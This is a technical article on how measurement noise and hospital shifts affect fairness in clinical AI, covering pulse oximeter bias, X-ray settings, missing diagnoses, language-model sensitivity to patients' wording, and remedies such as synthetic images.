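A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen saturation by shining red and infrared light through a finger and measuring how much the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the reading tends to be too high in patients with darker skin. A sample of arterial blood gives a more accurate value. When the sample shows low oxygen despite a reassuring oximeter reading, the patient has occult (hidden) hypoxemia.

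Sjoding and others drew attention to the problem in 2020. They defined occult hypoxemia as an arterial oxygen saturation below 88% despite an oximeter reading of 92% to 96%, according to *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*. At the University of Michigan Hospital, occult hypoxemia was present in 11.7% of readings in that range for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. In a second sample from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

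These percentages are the share of reassuring readings that are wrong, not false-negative rates, so they also depend on how common hypoxemia is. Suppose an oximeter misses 20% of hypoxemia in both groups and gives no false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 readings in group 1 come from patients with hypoxemia, 20 of the 920 reassuring readings are wrong, or 2.2%. If 200 of 1,000 do in group 2, 40 of the 840 reassuring readings are wrong, or 4.8%. The second figure is more than twice the first, although the TPRs are equal.

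But prevalence probably doesn't explain the whole difference. In the Michigan data, the AUC for detecting low arterial saturation from the oximeter reading was 0.84 in Black patients and 0.89 in White patients. AUC does not depend on prevalence, though it can depend on how far below normal the patients' saturation is. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans' hospitals, found that readings in Black patients were more biased and less precise.

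Bias and imprecision affect the error rates differently. Suppose an alarm sounds when the reading is below 90%. Patients who need oxygen have a true saturation of 87%, the others have 92%, and the measurement errors follow a normal distribution.

| | Average error | Standard deviation | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 2 points | 93% | 16% |
| Group 2, biased readings | +2 points | 2 points | 69% | 2% |
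| Group 2, biased and less precise readings | +2 points | 3 points | 63% | 9% |

Bias alone lowers group 2's TPR and FPR, and setting its alarm threshold at 92% would make both equal to group 1's again. If group 2's readings are also less precise, the same correction gives a TPR of 84% and an FPR of 25%, both worse than in group 1, because imprecision makes the readings rank patients less accurately.

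Later studies mostly agree on the direction of the error but not on its size. *Analysis of Discrepancies* covered 87,971 patients in five databases and found that pulse oximeter accuracy differed between Asian, Black, Hispanic and White patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, occult hypoxemia occurred in 9.6% of readings in Black children and 5.8% in White children, although the average bias differed by only 0.8 points between the two groups and the standard deviation was the same. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that occult hypoxemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is not enough evidence to draw firm conclusions about unequal harm.

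*Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* found no clinically significant link between error and skin pigmentation in 579 patients at one centre. The average error in each racial group was within about half a point of zero. Skin colour varied widely within each group, so race is a poor substitute for measuring it. A small average error also does not rule out a problem at the threshold. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports acceptable average agreement in an analysis that recorded skin tone, but occult hypoxemia occurred in 18.9% of observations in people with dark skin, compared with 6.2% with medium skin and 6.6% with light skin.

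The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), in January 2025. It was still marked as a draft in April 2026, and its recommendations are not binding. It recommends assessing participants' skin tone by eye, on the Monk scale, and with an objective measure of colour. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, it also recommends that manufacturers test at least 150 people across three skin-tone groups. Earlier voluntary guidance had limited effect. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 terms relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour.

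A prediction model that uses the reading inherits the error, though its other inputs may dilute it. Suppose a logistic model lowers the log-odds of deterioration by 0.2 for each extra point of saturation. A reading that is 2 points too high cuts the odds by a third, so a patient with a 30% risk appears to have a 22% risk. If the threshold is 25%, the model misses every sick patient whose risk would have been between 25% and 33% with a correct reading. The loss in TPR therefore depends on how many sick patients are in that band.

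There is little direct evidence about such models. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* tested models that estimate the oxygen pressure in arterial blood from oximeter readings. The neural network's root mean square error was about 5% larger in Black patients (88.7) than in White patients (84.6). This difference doesn't establish a TPR gap, because root mean square error doesn't measure whether the estimates were too high or too low, or how many patients ended up on the wrong side of a treatment threshold.

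An audit can also miss the problem entirely if its labels come from the oximeter. If "hypoxemia" means a reading below 90%, patients with occult hypoxemia count as healthy. When the model doesn't flag them, they count as true negatives, and the TPR calculation excludes them.

### X-ray exposure, processing and view

An X-ray's appearance depends on the exposure, the image-processing software and the view (the direction of the beam relative to the patient). Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that such settings affect how models recognise a patient's race. Some of the apparent racial information in an X-ray may therefore come from how staff took the image rather than from the patient's anatomy.

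The same settings can affect disease scores, which lowers one group's scores relative to another's if more of its X-rays are in a low-scoring view. Lotter used a separate threshold for each view, which reduced the underdiagnosis gap that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues described.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1. In bedside X-rays, healthy patients average 0 and sick patients average 2. In X-rays taken standing, both averages are 1 lower. Bedside X-rays make up 70% of group 1's images and 30% of group 2's, among both sick and healthy patients.

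| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | FPR, group 1 | FPR, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 1 | 74% | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| Threshold of 1 at the bedside, 0 standing | 84% | 84% | 16% | 16% |

The second row closes both gaps because the model scores both groups alike within each view. Separate thresholds for each view would not correct a ranking problem, which could arise if bedside images also hid faint signs of disease. They also would not correct a gap caused by exposure or processing within a view.

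### Diagnoses missing from the record

Models often represent a diagnosis as 1 if the record contains it and 0 if it does not. Wu, Dahlem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collecting data when missingness is unknown* that, where under-reporting is common, a zero may mean that the patient does not have the condition, or that nobody diagnosed or recorded it.

Suppose a model predicts diabetes by flagging patients with a recorded diagnosis of high blood pressure. In both groups, 70% of future diabetes patients and 30% of the others have high blood pressure. If the diagnosis is missing for 41% of patients with high blood pressure in group 1, the TPR is 0.7 × 0.59 = 41% and the FPR is 0.3 × 0.59 = 18%. If it is missing for 47% in group 2, the rates are 37% and 16%, so the model misses a larger share of future diabetes patients in group 2 but wrongly flags a smaller share of the others.

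Those two shares of missing diagnoses come from *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), which compared the health records of 134,513 people in a US research programme with their survey answers. High blood pressure was missing from the records of 41% of people who reported it and had no trouble getting care. It was missing for 47% of those who reported it and had delayed care or struggled to pay for care. People who had trouble getting care had significantly more missing diagnoses for 29 of 37 conditions.

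Zink and colleagues then trained a model to predict type 2 diabetes within two years, using only the health records.

| | Standard care | Cost problems | Delayed care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 66.4% | 58.2% | 57.0% |
| TPR after adding self-reported conditions | not given | 69.4% | not given |

The AUCs did not differ significantly. Patients with delayed care also had a slightly lower FPR, by about 2 points if the reported gap in balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and 1 − FPR) refers to these patients. With roughly normal scores and the model's overall AUC of 0.754, a 2-point fall in FPR would lower TPR by only 2 or 3 points. Most of the 9-point gap in TPR would then come from the model ranking these patients less accurately, which is consistent with missing diagnoses removing information as well as lowering scores.

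Adding self-reported conditions largely closed the TPR gaps. Adding an indicator of who had standard care made little difference, so missing information seems to explain the gaps better than a difference in baseline risk does.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, or about 312, developed recorded diabetes. Even if all of them had belonged to one group, a TPR of 57% would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±5.5 points. The published interval is ±0.7 points, which is too narrow for that number of patients. The outcome also came from health records, so the study counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. If the model misses them more often than it misses diagnosed patients, the true TPR is lower, probably by the most among people with poor access to care.

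#### Why the direction can vary

*The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) analyses the same problem in risk models for US public agencies. These agencies often hold medical records for people on public insurance but not for the privately insured, whose unrecorded visits appear as zeros. The paper reports flag rates instead of TPR and FPR. But if a group's flag rate falls while its prevalence stays the same, at least one of its TPR and FPR must have fallen.

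In one experiment, models were trained to predict income from California census data after between 0% and 90% of one group's values for a single feature were replaced with zeros. Erasing years of education or weekly working hours made the model select fewer people from the affected group as high earners, and more zeros generally made the shortfall larger. Erasing prior convictions in a dataset on reoffending had the same effect.

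The effect can reverse in theory. Suppose a health-risk score adds up visits to paediatricians and visits to doctors for adults. People with many of one usually have few of the other, so the two counts partly cancel and most totals are close to the average. Erasing one count spreads the scores out, which can push more of the affected group above a high threshold. Akpinar and colleagues found this pattern uncommon in their data, where features that raised risk tended to rise together.

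When a model flags a fixed number of people, missing records in one group can also affect the other. In a county's data on newborns, the researchers erased the behavioural health records of parents who were not on Medicaid (public insurance). A model that flagged a fixed share of families for extra support then selected Medicaid families about 10% more often. A hospital with a fixed number of places on a care programme would face the same trade-off.

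Standard repairs did not work reliably. Filling in every zero with an estimated value reversed the disparity in the reoffending data, because many of the zeros were correct. Training only on people with non-zero values recovered the true relationship but made the disparity worse. The model still had to predict from incomplete records, and it had not learned to rely more on related features, as a model trained on incomplete records does. Feng, Calmon and Wang, in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values*, likewise warn that filling in missing values before classification can worsen discrimination.

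Akpinar and colleagues had more success with a method that estimates how often each group's values are missing. It corrects the training for this and replaces each zero with the average true value of that group's entries recorded as zero. The method reduced the disparities with little or no loss of accuracy. Few researchers check for this problem. *Machine Learning and Public Health* (2025) reviewed 35 studies and found no discussion of whether missing data affected some groups more than others.

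### Typing errors and hesitant wording in patient messages

Patients also differ in how they write. Someone with limited English may make more typing errors, and an anxious patient may use more hesitant language. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether such differences change the advice language models give. They used 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex.

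They altered each message in nine ways. Two changed or removed the patient's gender, and two added uncertain wording ("maybe", "I think") or colourful wording ("oh god", "really"). The other five changed only the typing, including one that inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions and another that added spaces or line breaks at 1.5%. Four models then gave advice, and the researchers recorded whether the advice was for the patient to manage the problem at home, visit a clinician or receive a resource such as a laboratory test.

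Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers subtracted the changes they saw when they reran the original. The table shows the remaining increase, in percentage points, averaged over the four models. "Wrongly reduced care" means that the answer switched to less care although clinicians had recommended more.

| Alteration | Home care: any change in answer | Home care: wrongly reduced care | Visit: wrongly reduced care |
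|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

All of these increases were statistically significant except the 1.1 for typing errors.

The rate of wrongly reduced care is related to the TPR for needing care, but it counts only the patients the model newly misses, not those it newly finds. Suppose 60 of 100 patients need a visit, and typing errors cause the model to miss 4 it had found and find 3 it had missed. The rate of wrongly reduced care is 4% (4 of 100), while the TPR falls by only 1.7 percentage points (1 of 60). Switches in both directions may be why Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy on these messages.

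Women fared worse than men on most alterations. On whether to visit a clinician, the models changed their advice more often for women and more often wrongly advised them against a visit. On home care, the advice often changed more for men, but the models wrongly told more women to look after themselves. When the messages contained extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women than for men. Some of that difference may already have existed on the original messages, so the 7% does not necessarily measure how much the spaces changed the gap.

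The result for extra spaces may have another weakness. The published example of this alteration contains the stray word "male" twice in a message from a female patient. This could be a typesetting error, but if the test messages also contained the word, the alteration mixed a formatting change with a false gender cue.

In a second experiment, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, some through simulated conversations. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points under all seven alterations tested. Differences between men and women that existed on the original cases tended to persist, but swapping or removing gender reduced them.

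The four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, all predate 2025, so the percentages describe older systems. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) continued the work with 800 clinical cases and three expert readings of each. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher on the first study, told Zewe in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the models are fragile to changes that do not affect human clinicians. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) examines another feature of patients' writing, how they frame a question.

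Gourabathina and colleagues used the same rate of typing errors for men and women. This measures whether the models handle errors less well for one gender, but not what happens if one group's messages contain more errors. They had no messages from patients with limited English on which to base the rate.

### Matching the noise to each group

Testing both groups with equal noise can even make the wrong group look disadvantaged. Suppose a model's TPR is 80% in both groups on clean inputs, but 60% in group 1 and 70% in group 2 on degraded inputs.

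| | TPR, group 1 | TPR, group 2 | Gap (group 1 minus group 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degraded inputs | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 20% degraded in each group | 76% | 78% | −2 points |
| 10% degraded in group 1, 40% in group 2 | 78% | 76% | +2 points |

Group 1 appears worse off in the equal test because the model handles that group's degraded inputs less well. In the hospital, group 2 is worse off because it has four times the share of degraded inputs.

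A hospital can test for this as follows.

1. Measure the noise in each group against a better source. Arterial samples can serve for oximeters, patient surveys for missing diagnoses, and real messages for typing errors. For X-rays, image files often record the view and exposure.
2. Where numbers allow, measure it separately in sick and healthy patients, because noise among the sick determines the TPR and noise among the healthy determines the FPR.
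3. Degrade clean inputs at each group's measured rate, keeping the threshold fixed, and calculate the gaps.
4. Repeat the test with the overall rate applied to everyone.

The difference between the last two runs shows how much of the gap comes from unequal noise. If group 1 in the example is twice as large as group 2, the overall rate is 20%, and unequal noise moves the gap by 4 points, from −2 to +2.

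A single rate can describe missing values, but not errors that vary in size. For an oximeter, the hospital could take a patient's arterial saturation and add an error drawn at random from real errors in the same skin-tone group. The error should come from a patient with similar arterial saturation, since an oximeter may be less accurate when oxygen is low.

When there is no better source for the rate of missing values, Akpinar and colleagues estimate it from the records themselves. They train a second model to predict, from a person's other data and outcome, whether a field will contain a non-zero value, then average its predictions over people whose field does contain one. If the other data make it clear who should have a non-zero value, the average is the share of such values that reach the record. If not, the average is too low and the method overestimates how much is missing. The method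 also assumes that values go missing at random within each group, which is doubtful if sicker patients see more doctors. Hospitals should therefore try a range of rates.

Many test sets already contain the noise that the hospital wants to study, and adding more would count it twice. The better comparison is then between the existing records and a repaired version. Zink and colleagues came close to this by adding self-reported conditions, but they also retrained the model, so their result combines the effects of fuller records and a new model. To isolate the effect of the missing diagnoses, a hospital could fill them in from the survey and rerun the original model at the same threshold.

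## Whether fairness survives a move to another hospital

A corruption test changes the images but not the patients. When a hospital adopts a model developed elsewhere, the scanners, the patients, the prevalence of disease and the way staff record diagnoses can all change at once. Public chest X-ray datasets differ widely in these respects. In the datasets Yang and colleagues used, 10% of the images from Stanford are labelled "No Finding", compared with 40% of those from Boston and 54% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Patients over 80 make up 23% of the images from Alicante in Spain but only 1% of the NIH images.

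Testing at a new hospital covers more kinds of change than adding noise does, but it can't isolate the effect of noise. Suppose the TPR gap is zero at the first hospital and 10 points at the second. If engineers degrade the first hospital's images to imitate the second's scanner, and the gap becomes 4 points, image quality probably explains about 4 of the 10. The other 6 come from differences in patients or labels, or from an imperfect imitation of the scanner. A gap that stays the same across hospitals is just as hard to interpret, because a worse scanner could widen it by 8 points while an easier mix of cases narrows it by 8.

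Hospitals may label cases differently, a problem that corruption tests avoid. The earlier pneumonia model flags 95% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, so its TPR is 80% when the two are equally common. If staff at the new hospital record only the severe cases, the TPR rises to 95%, although no patient's score has changed. The unrecorded mild cases are now labelled healthy, so the model's correct flags for them count as false positives. If staff miss mild cases more often in one group, this alone can create a gap between groups.

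Moving a model to another hospital can disprove a general claim that it is fair. If its error rates were equal across subgroups at the first hospital but differ at the second, that equality depended on something that changed, possibly image quality.

### AUC carries over better than fairness

Yang and colleagues tested how well a model's fairness at the hospital where it was trained predicts its fairness at other hospitals. They trained 3,456 convolutional networks on the Boston X-rays (MIMIC-CXR), one for each combination of four labels, four patient attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random starts. The attributes were age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. They then tested the models on a merged dataset of X-rays from Stanford, the NIH, Alicante and Hanoi, plus a second set from Bethesda, where the NIH is based.

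Models with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC on the outside data, for all 16 combinations of label and attribute. Fairness gaps were much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap elsewhere was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For pneumothorax, with sex and race combined as the attribute, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three.

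The correlation of −0.50 is imprecise. Its published p-value of 0.0044 corresponds to about 31 models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.7 to −0.2. But a hospital choosing a model needs a strong positive correlation, and half of the combinations didn't have one. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the FDA did not require developers to validate clinical AI models on outside data, so a buyer might see only the gap on the developer's own data.

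One complication is that the experiment merged the outside datasets. According to the published image counts, the NIH supplied about 40% of the outside images of patients aged 18 to 40, but only about 1% of those of patients over 80. A gap between these age groups is therefore partly a difference between hospitals, a problem that also affected Lotfinia and colleagues' pooled results.

The thresholds may also have changed. Yang and colleagues chose thresholds that maximized F1, separately for each dataset. If they did this for the outside data too, a change in prevalence would have moved the thresholds. Suppose scores average 0 in negatives and 2 in positives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. F1 is highest at a threshold of 1.7 when prevalence is 10%, and at 1.0 when prevalence is 40%. Lowering the threshold from 1.7 to 1.0 raises the FPR from 5% to 16%, even though the score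 distributions have not changed. The theorem that a change in prevalence does not affect TPR and FPR assumes a fixed threshold.

These were older networks, but gaps still vary between hospitals with newer ones. In Lotfinia and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the median gap in false-positive rate between racial groups was twice as large in Boston as at Stanford.

### A sex gap that opened in Boston

Yang and colleagues give an example of how a gap can appear when a model moves the other way. They trained a "No Finding" model on Stanford X-rays and tested it in Boston. A false positive for this label is a missed case.

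| | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR gap at Stanford | | | about 0 |
| Change in FPR after the move | +3.9 points | +0.8 points | +3.1 points |
| FPR gap in Boston | | | +3.2 points |

After the move, the share of ill patients the model missed rose by 3.9 points among women and 0.8 points among men, so the gap between the sexes changed by 3.1 points.

The published starting gap of −0.1 points doesn't match the other figures. Adding 3.1 to −0.1 gives 3.0, but adding it to +0.1 gives the reported 3.2. Rounding could hardly explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that the starting gap is men minus women and the final gap is women minus men. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, contains the same four numbers. The error makes little practical difference because the starting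 gap was not statistically significant with either sign.

The calculation shows where the damage occurred but not what caused it. "No Finding" is four times as common in Boston as at Stanford, so a new F1-based threshold could have raised both FPRs. Differences in equipment, women's ages or how radiologists wrote their reports could have added to the rise for women. Yang and colleagues conclude that reducing the effect of the move on women would help, but a hospital would first have to find out which part of the move caused it.

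### Why the smallest gap at home was a poor guide

Medical image models often encode a patient's age, sex or race even when they aren't trained to. Yang and colleagues froze each trained network and fitted a new final layer to predict the attribute, using the AUC of that prediction to measure how much demographic information the network encodes. Models that encoded more tended to have larger fairness gaps in Boston, with a correlation of 0.82 for "No Finding" and age. However, a network can encode demographic information without using it to predict disease.

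Several training methods reduced the gaps on data from the hospital where the models were trained. When models were trained the ordinary way to detect an enlarged heart, the false-negative rate differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. GroupDRO and DANN closed this gap with a similar AUC. GroupDRO gives more weight to the group with the worst results. DANN trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's internal features, and trains the first network to prevent that prediction from succeeding. However, the accuracy of predicted probabilities differed more between groups in the fairer "No Finding" models.

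Yang and colleagues then asked which model a developer should choose when only home data are available. They kept the models with a good AUC and tried eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. For each rule, they compared the chosen model's outside gap with the smallest outside gap of any model. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led, on average, to smaller outside gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. Among the training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap.

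An invented example suggests why. Suppose that, without any equipment effect, sick patients' scores would average 1 above the threshold in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. Old equipment at the first hospital lowers all of group 2's scores by 0.5. Model A ignores the patient's group, while Model B recognises the group from the image and adds 0.5 to group 2's scores to compensate. The second hospital uses the same new equipment for everyone.

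| | TPR gap at the first hospital (group 1 minus group 2) | TPR gap at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | +15 points | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | −9 points |

A developer who chose the model with the smallest gap at the home hospital would pick model B, whose correction is wrong at the second hospital. But if the second hospital had the same old equipment for group 2, model B would be the better choice. Low encoding is therefore a sensible default when nobody knows what will change, but it doesn't guarantee fairness at the new hospital.

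The smallest of many measured gaps is usually small partly by chance, so it tends to be larger in new patients.

The published p-value for the advantage of low encoding, about 10⁻⁹⁴, makes the advantage look more certain than it is. A rank test that compared two rules over 42 combinations could not give a value below 10⁻²⁵. The figure probably comes from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the data, and drawing more resamples would have made it even smaller. Less demographic information is also not always better. Yang and colleagues point out that sex directly affects how common some diseases are, such as breast cancer, and that a model should then use sex to the extent that it actually matters.

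### Testing which part of the data changed

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) developed statistical tests to identify what differs between two sites. To conclude that equalized odds carries over, they assume, as the prevalence-only theorem does, that patients in the same group with the same true condition have the same distribution of inputs at both sites.

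For a diagnostic model, the tests proceed as follows.

1. Assume a causal order. Age and sex affect which disease a patient has, and all three affect the image.
2. Compare age and sex directly between the sites.
3. Compare the diagnoses after weighting patients so that both sites have the same mix of ages and sexes.
4. Compare the images after weighting for age, sex and diagnosis. An image has too many pixels to compare directly, so use the output of a model trained on the first site's images.

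Rarer kinds of patient get larger weights. If 80% of patients at one site are young, each young patient gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and each old patient gets 1/0.2 = 5, so both groups count equally. If a difference remains after weighting, the site itself affects that variable. For example, a difference in step 4 means the images differ even among similar patients with the same disease.

Schrouff and colleagues applied the tests to two models. The first, which identified skin conditions from photographs, was trained on US patients and tested on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The second used records from the first 24 hours of intensive care to predict whether a patient would stay more than three days. It was trained on data from general intensive care units and tested on data from cardiac units in the same Boston hospital.

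| | Skin photographs, US to Colombia | Intensive care, general to cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Age and sex | Older patients, similar sex mix | Older patients, more men |
| Earlier illnesses | Not tested | Different for 5 of 30 |
| Treatments | Not tested | Different |
| Images or measurements | Different | No significant difference |
| Diagnosis or outcome | Different for 3 of 27 categories | No significant difference |
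| Largest accuracy gap between age groups | Rose from 1 point to 13 | About 7 points in both |

In the skin study, even the number of photographs per case differed. Older women with one common benign growth had a median of three photographs in the US data and five in the Colombian data. The model averaged its internal features over a patient's photographs, so the number of photographs could affect its output.

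The stable 7-point accuracy gap between the highest and lowest groups in intensive care is misleading, because the groups changed places. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worse-served in the general units but among the better-served in the cardiac units. Accuracy gaps can also change with prevalence alone.

The tests are better at finding differences than at ruling them out. The researchers illustrated the comparison of outcomes with older men who had a solid tumour and were taking drugs to support their blood pressure. The general units had 55 such patients and the cardiac units had 16, so only a very large difference would show up. The image test can also miss any change that does not affect the summary model's output. The results also depend on the assumed causal order and on what the records contain. For example, the reason for admission probably drove many of the differences in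 intensive care, but it was not among the variables.

Step 4 is the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know about image corruption. If the images differ among similar patients with the same diagnosis, equipment is a plausible cause, but the patients may also have milder disease or a different skin tone.

### Why a repair for one change can fail

Many repairs assume that only one thing has changed. A common way to estimate prevalence at a new hospital, without any diagnoses, is to work backwards from the share of patients whom the model flags:

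prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Suppose the TPR was 80% and the FPR 10% at the first hospital, and the model flags 24% of patients at the second. The estimated prevalence at the second hospital is (0.24 − 0.10)/0.70, or 20%. But if the second hospital's noisier scanner has lowered the TPR to 60% and the FPR to 6%, the true prevalence is (0.24 − 0.06)/0.54, or 33%. A developer who adjusted the threshold for a prevalence of 20% would be using the wrong figure, because the formula assumes that the TPR and FPR are the same at both hospitals.

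Schrouff and colleagues tried to make the intensive care model fairer by adjusting its predictions after training so that error rates were equal across age groups in the general units. Their measure of equalized odds averages the gap among patients with long stays and the gap among all other patients.

| | General units, before | General units, after | Cardiac units, before | Cardiac units, after |
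|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap | similar to the cardiac units | almost 0 | 5 points | 16 points |
| Accuracy gap by age | 7 points | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 11.4 points |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly where the researchers had fitted it, but it tripled the equalized odds gap in the cardiac units. It compensated for age differences in the general units, but the age pattern was different in the cardiac units, so it pushed some groups in the wrong direction. Separate thresholds for each group fail in the same way when the offset between the groups changes.

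Training a model to be fair at the original hospital would be enough if the new hospital differed only in its mix of ages and sexes, because patients within each group would be alike at both. Another remedy is to use only inputs whose relationship to the patient's group and condition is stable across sites. In the intensive care case, that rule would have left the model with no inputs. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting some data from the intended sites before choosing a remedy, and monitoring fairness after deployment.

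### Distorting the training images

Some developers try to train models so that their subgroup gaps change less under new conditions. The intensive care repair shows that results from one hospital are weak evidence that this works.

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested whether distorting training images would make demographic features harder to learn. They rotated, sheared, shrank and warped chest X-rays from Boston, then trained a network to detect ten findings. They also tried averaging the network's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each test image, which requires no retraining. The table gives the difference in error rate between groups, averaged over the findings, in percentage points.

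| | No distortion | Distorted training images | Distorted training and test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Age | 20.8 | 17.9 | 16.3 |
| Sex | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The abstract reports that training on distorted images led to reductions of 5%, 14% and 22%, which are 0.3, 2.9 and 0.6 points in absolute terms. The intervals are much wider than these changes. For race, they run from about 1 to 10 points both with and without distortion.

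Overall AUC fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724, and the age gap in AUC rose from 0.114 to 0.125. The error rate, like accuracy, depends on prevalence, so some of the age gap in error rate could exist without any gap in TPR or FPR. Wang and colleagues do show smaller TPR and FPR gaps for edema (fluid in the lungs).

Their explanation is that the distortions hide demographic shortcuts. This fits the results for race, which a network could identify less well from distorted images, but it fits the results for sex less well. The sex gap had the largest percentage reduction, even though a network could still identify sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.986 instead of 0.992.

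The main results come from held-out Boston patients, with Stanford results in an appendix, so the main results do not establish that the gaps stay smaller at another hospital. Rotation and warping also do not resemble noise or underexposure, and Islam and colleagues found that augmentation mostly protected models against the particular changes used in training.

### Synthetic training images

Generated images can represent patients whom a dataset lacks. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models to produce images with a chosen diagnosis and, in some versions, a chosen sex or other attribute. They added these images to the real training images.

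The chest X-ray experiment used 201,055 Stanford images for training and patients from both Stanford and NIH for testing. On the NIH images, which neither model had seen, the average AUC for five conditions rose by 5.2% and the sex gap in AUC fell by 44.6%. This is evidence of improvement under a shift, but AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, so the result doesn't show whether the TPR or FPR gaps shrank. The NIH data have no race labels, so the 31.7% reduction in the race gap in AUC applies only to Stanford.

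In the skin test, Ktena and colleagues measured TPR directly for three kinds of skin cancer. They trained on US patients and deliberately limited one sex to at most 100 images. When they tested on Australian patients, synthetic images generated for a specified diagnosis and sex raised the TPR by 63.5% relative to the baseline and made the sex gap about 7.5 times smaller. Judging the gain would also require the FPR. The diffusion model that generated the images had also trained on unlabelled images from Australia, which made the test easier than a move to an unknown clinic.

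In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues measured the false-positive rate for "No Finding" on outside data. They trained an image generator on about 68,000 Boston X-rays and the matching reports, adding each patient's age, race and sex to the text. They then used it to generate image variants for each report, covering both sexes and four racial groups. Using software that recognises age, race and sex, they removed images that did not match the requested traits, which left 565,154.

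The best method trained a classifier first on the synthetic images and then on 66,000 real ones. The table compares this classifier with one pretrained on everyday photographs and then trained only on real X-rays. Each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest values among eight groups, such as Black women or men aged 40 to 60.

| Test data and groups | FPR gap, real only | FPR gap, synthetic first | AUC gap, real only | AUC gap, synthetic first |
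|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, sex and race | 0.260 | 0.210 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Stanford, sex and race | 0.123 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Boston, sex and age | 0.614 | 0.519 | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Stanford, sex and age | 0.434 | 0.346 | 0.114 | 0.085 |
| NIH, sex and age | 0.349 | 0.269 | 0.210 | 0.168 |
| Alicante, sex and age | 0.603 | 0.490 | 0.295 | 0.315 |

The FPR gap shrank in all six comparisons, four of them outside Boston, and the average reduction was 19%. The evidence is strongest for the age groups at Stanford and Alicante, where the intervals for the two methods do not overlap. Overall AUC rose on every dataset, for example from 0.661 to 0.726 on the NIH images.

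The AUC also rose in 47 of the 48 subgroup comparisons, so the method did not even out the groups by making the ranking worse for the better-served ones. At Alicante, every group's AUC rose, but the AUC gap grew by 2 points because the best-served group gained more than the worst-served one. An auditor who looked only at that gap would wrongly conclude that the method had harmed a group.

The FPR results are harder to judge, because the smaller gaps could partly reflect levelling down. Classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest FPR gaps between age groups, but their AUCs were lower than the best method's. The remaining gaps were also very large. At Alicante, the share of ill patients whom the model classified as healthy still differed by 49 percentage points between two groups.

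The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Every classifier trained on synthetic images used the same demographically balanced set, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of balance from the effect of having eight times as many images. The balance was also imperfect. The generator produced about 98,000 acceptable images of Asian patients and about 156,000 for each of the other three groups, probably because its training data included few real Asian patients.

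### Erasing demographic information

If models that encode less demographic information stay fairer when moved to another hospital, a developer might try to remove that information. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, did this with two large medical image encoders, BiomedCLIP and RAD-DINO. They used LEACE, which alters the numbers an encoder produces so that no linear classifier can recover the erased attribute from the data LEACE was fitted on. They erased age, race and sex together, then trained small classifiers on the altered outputs.

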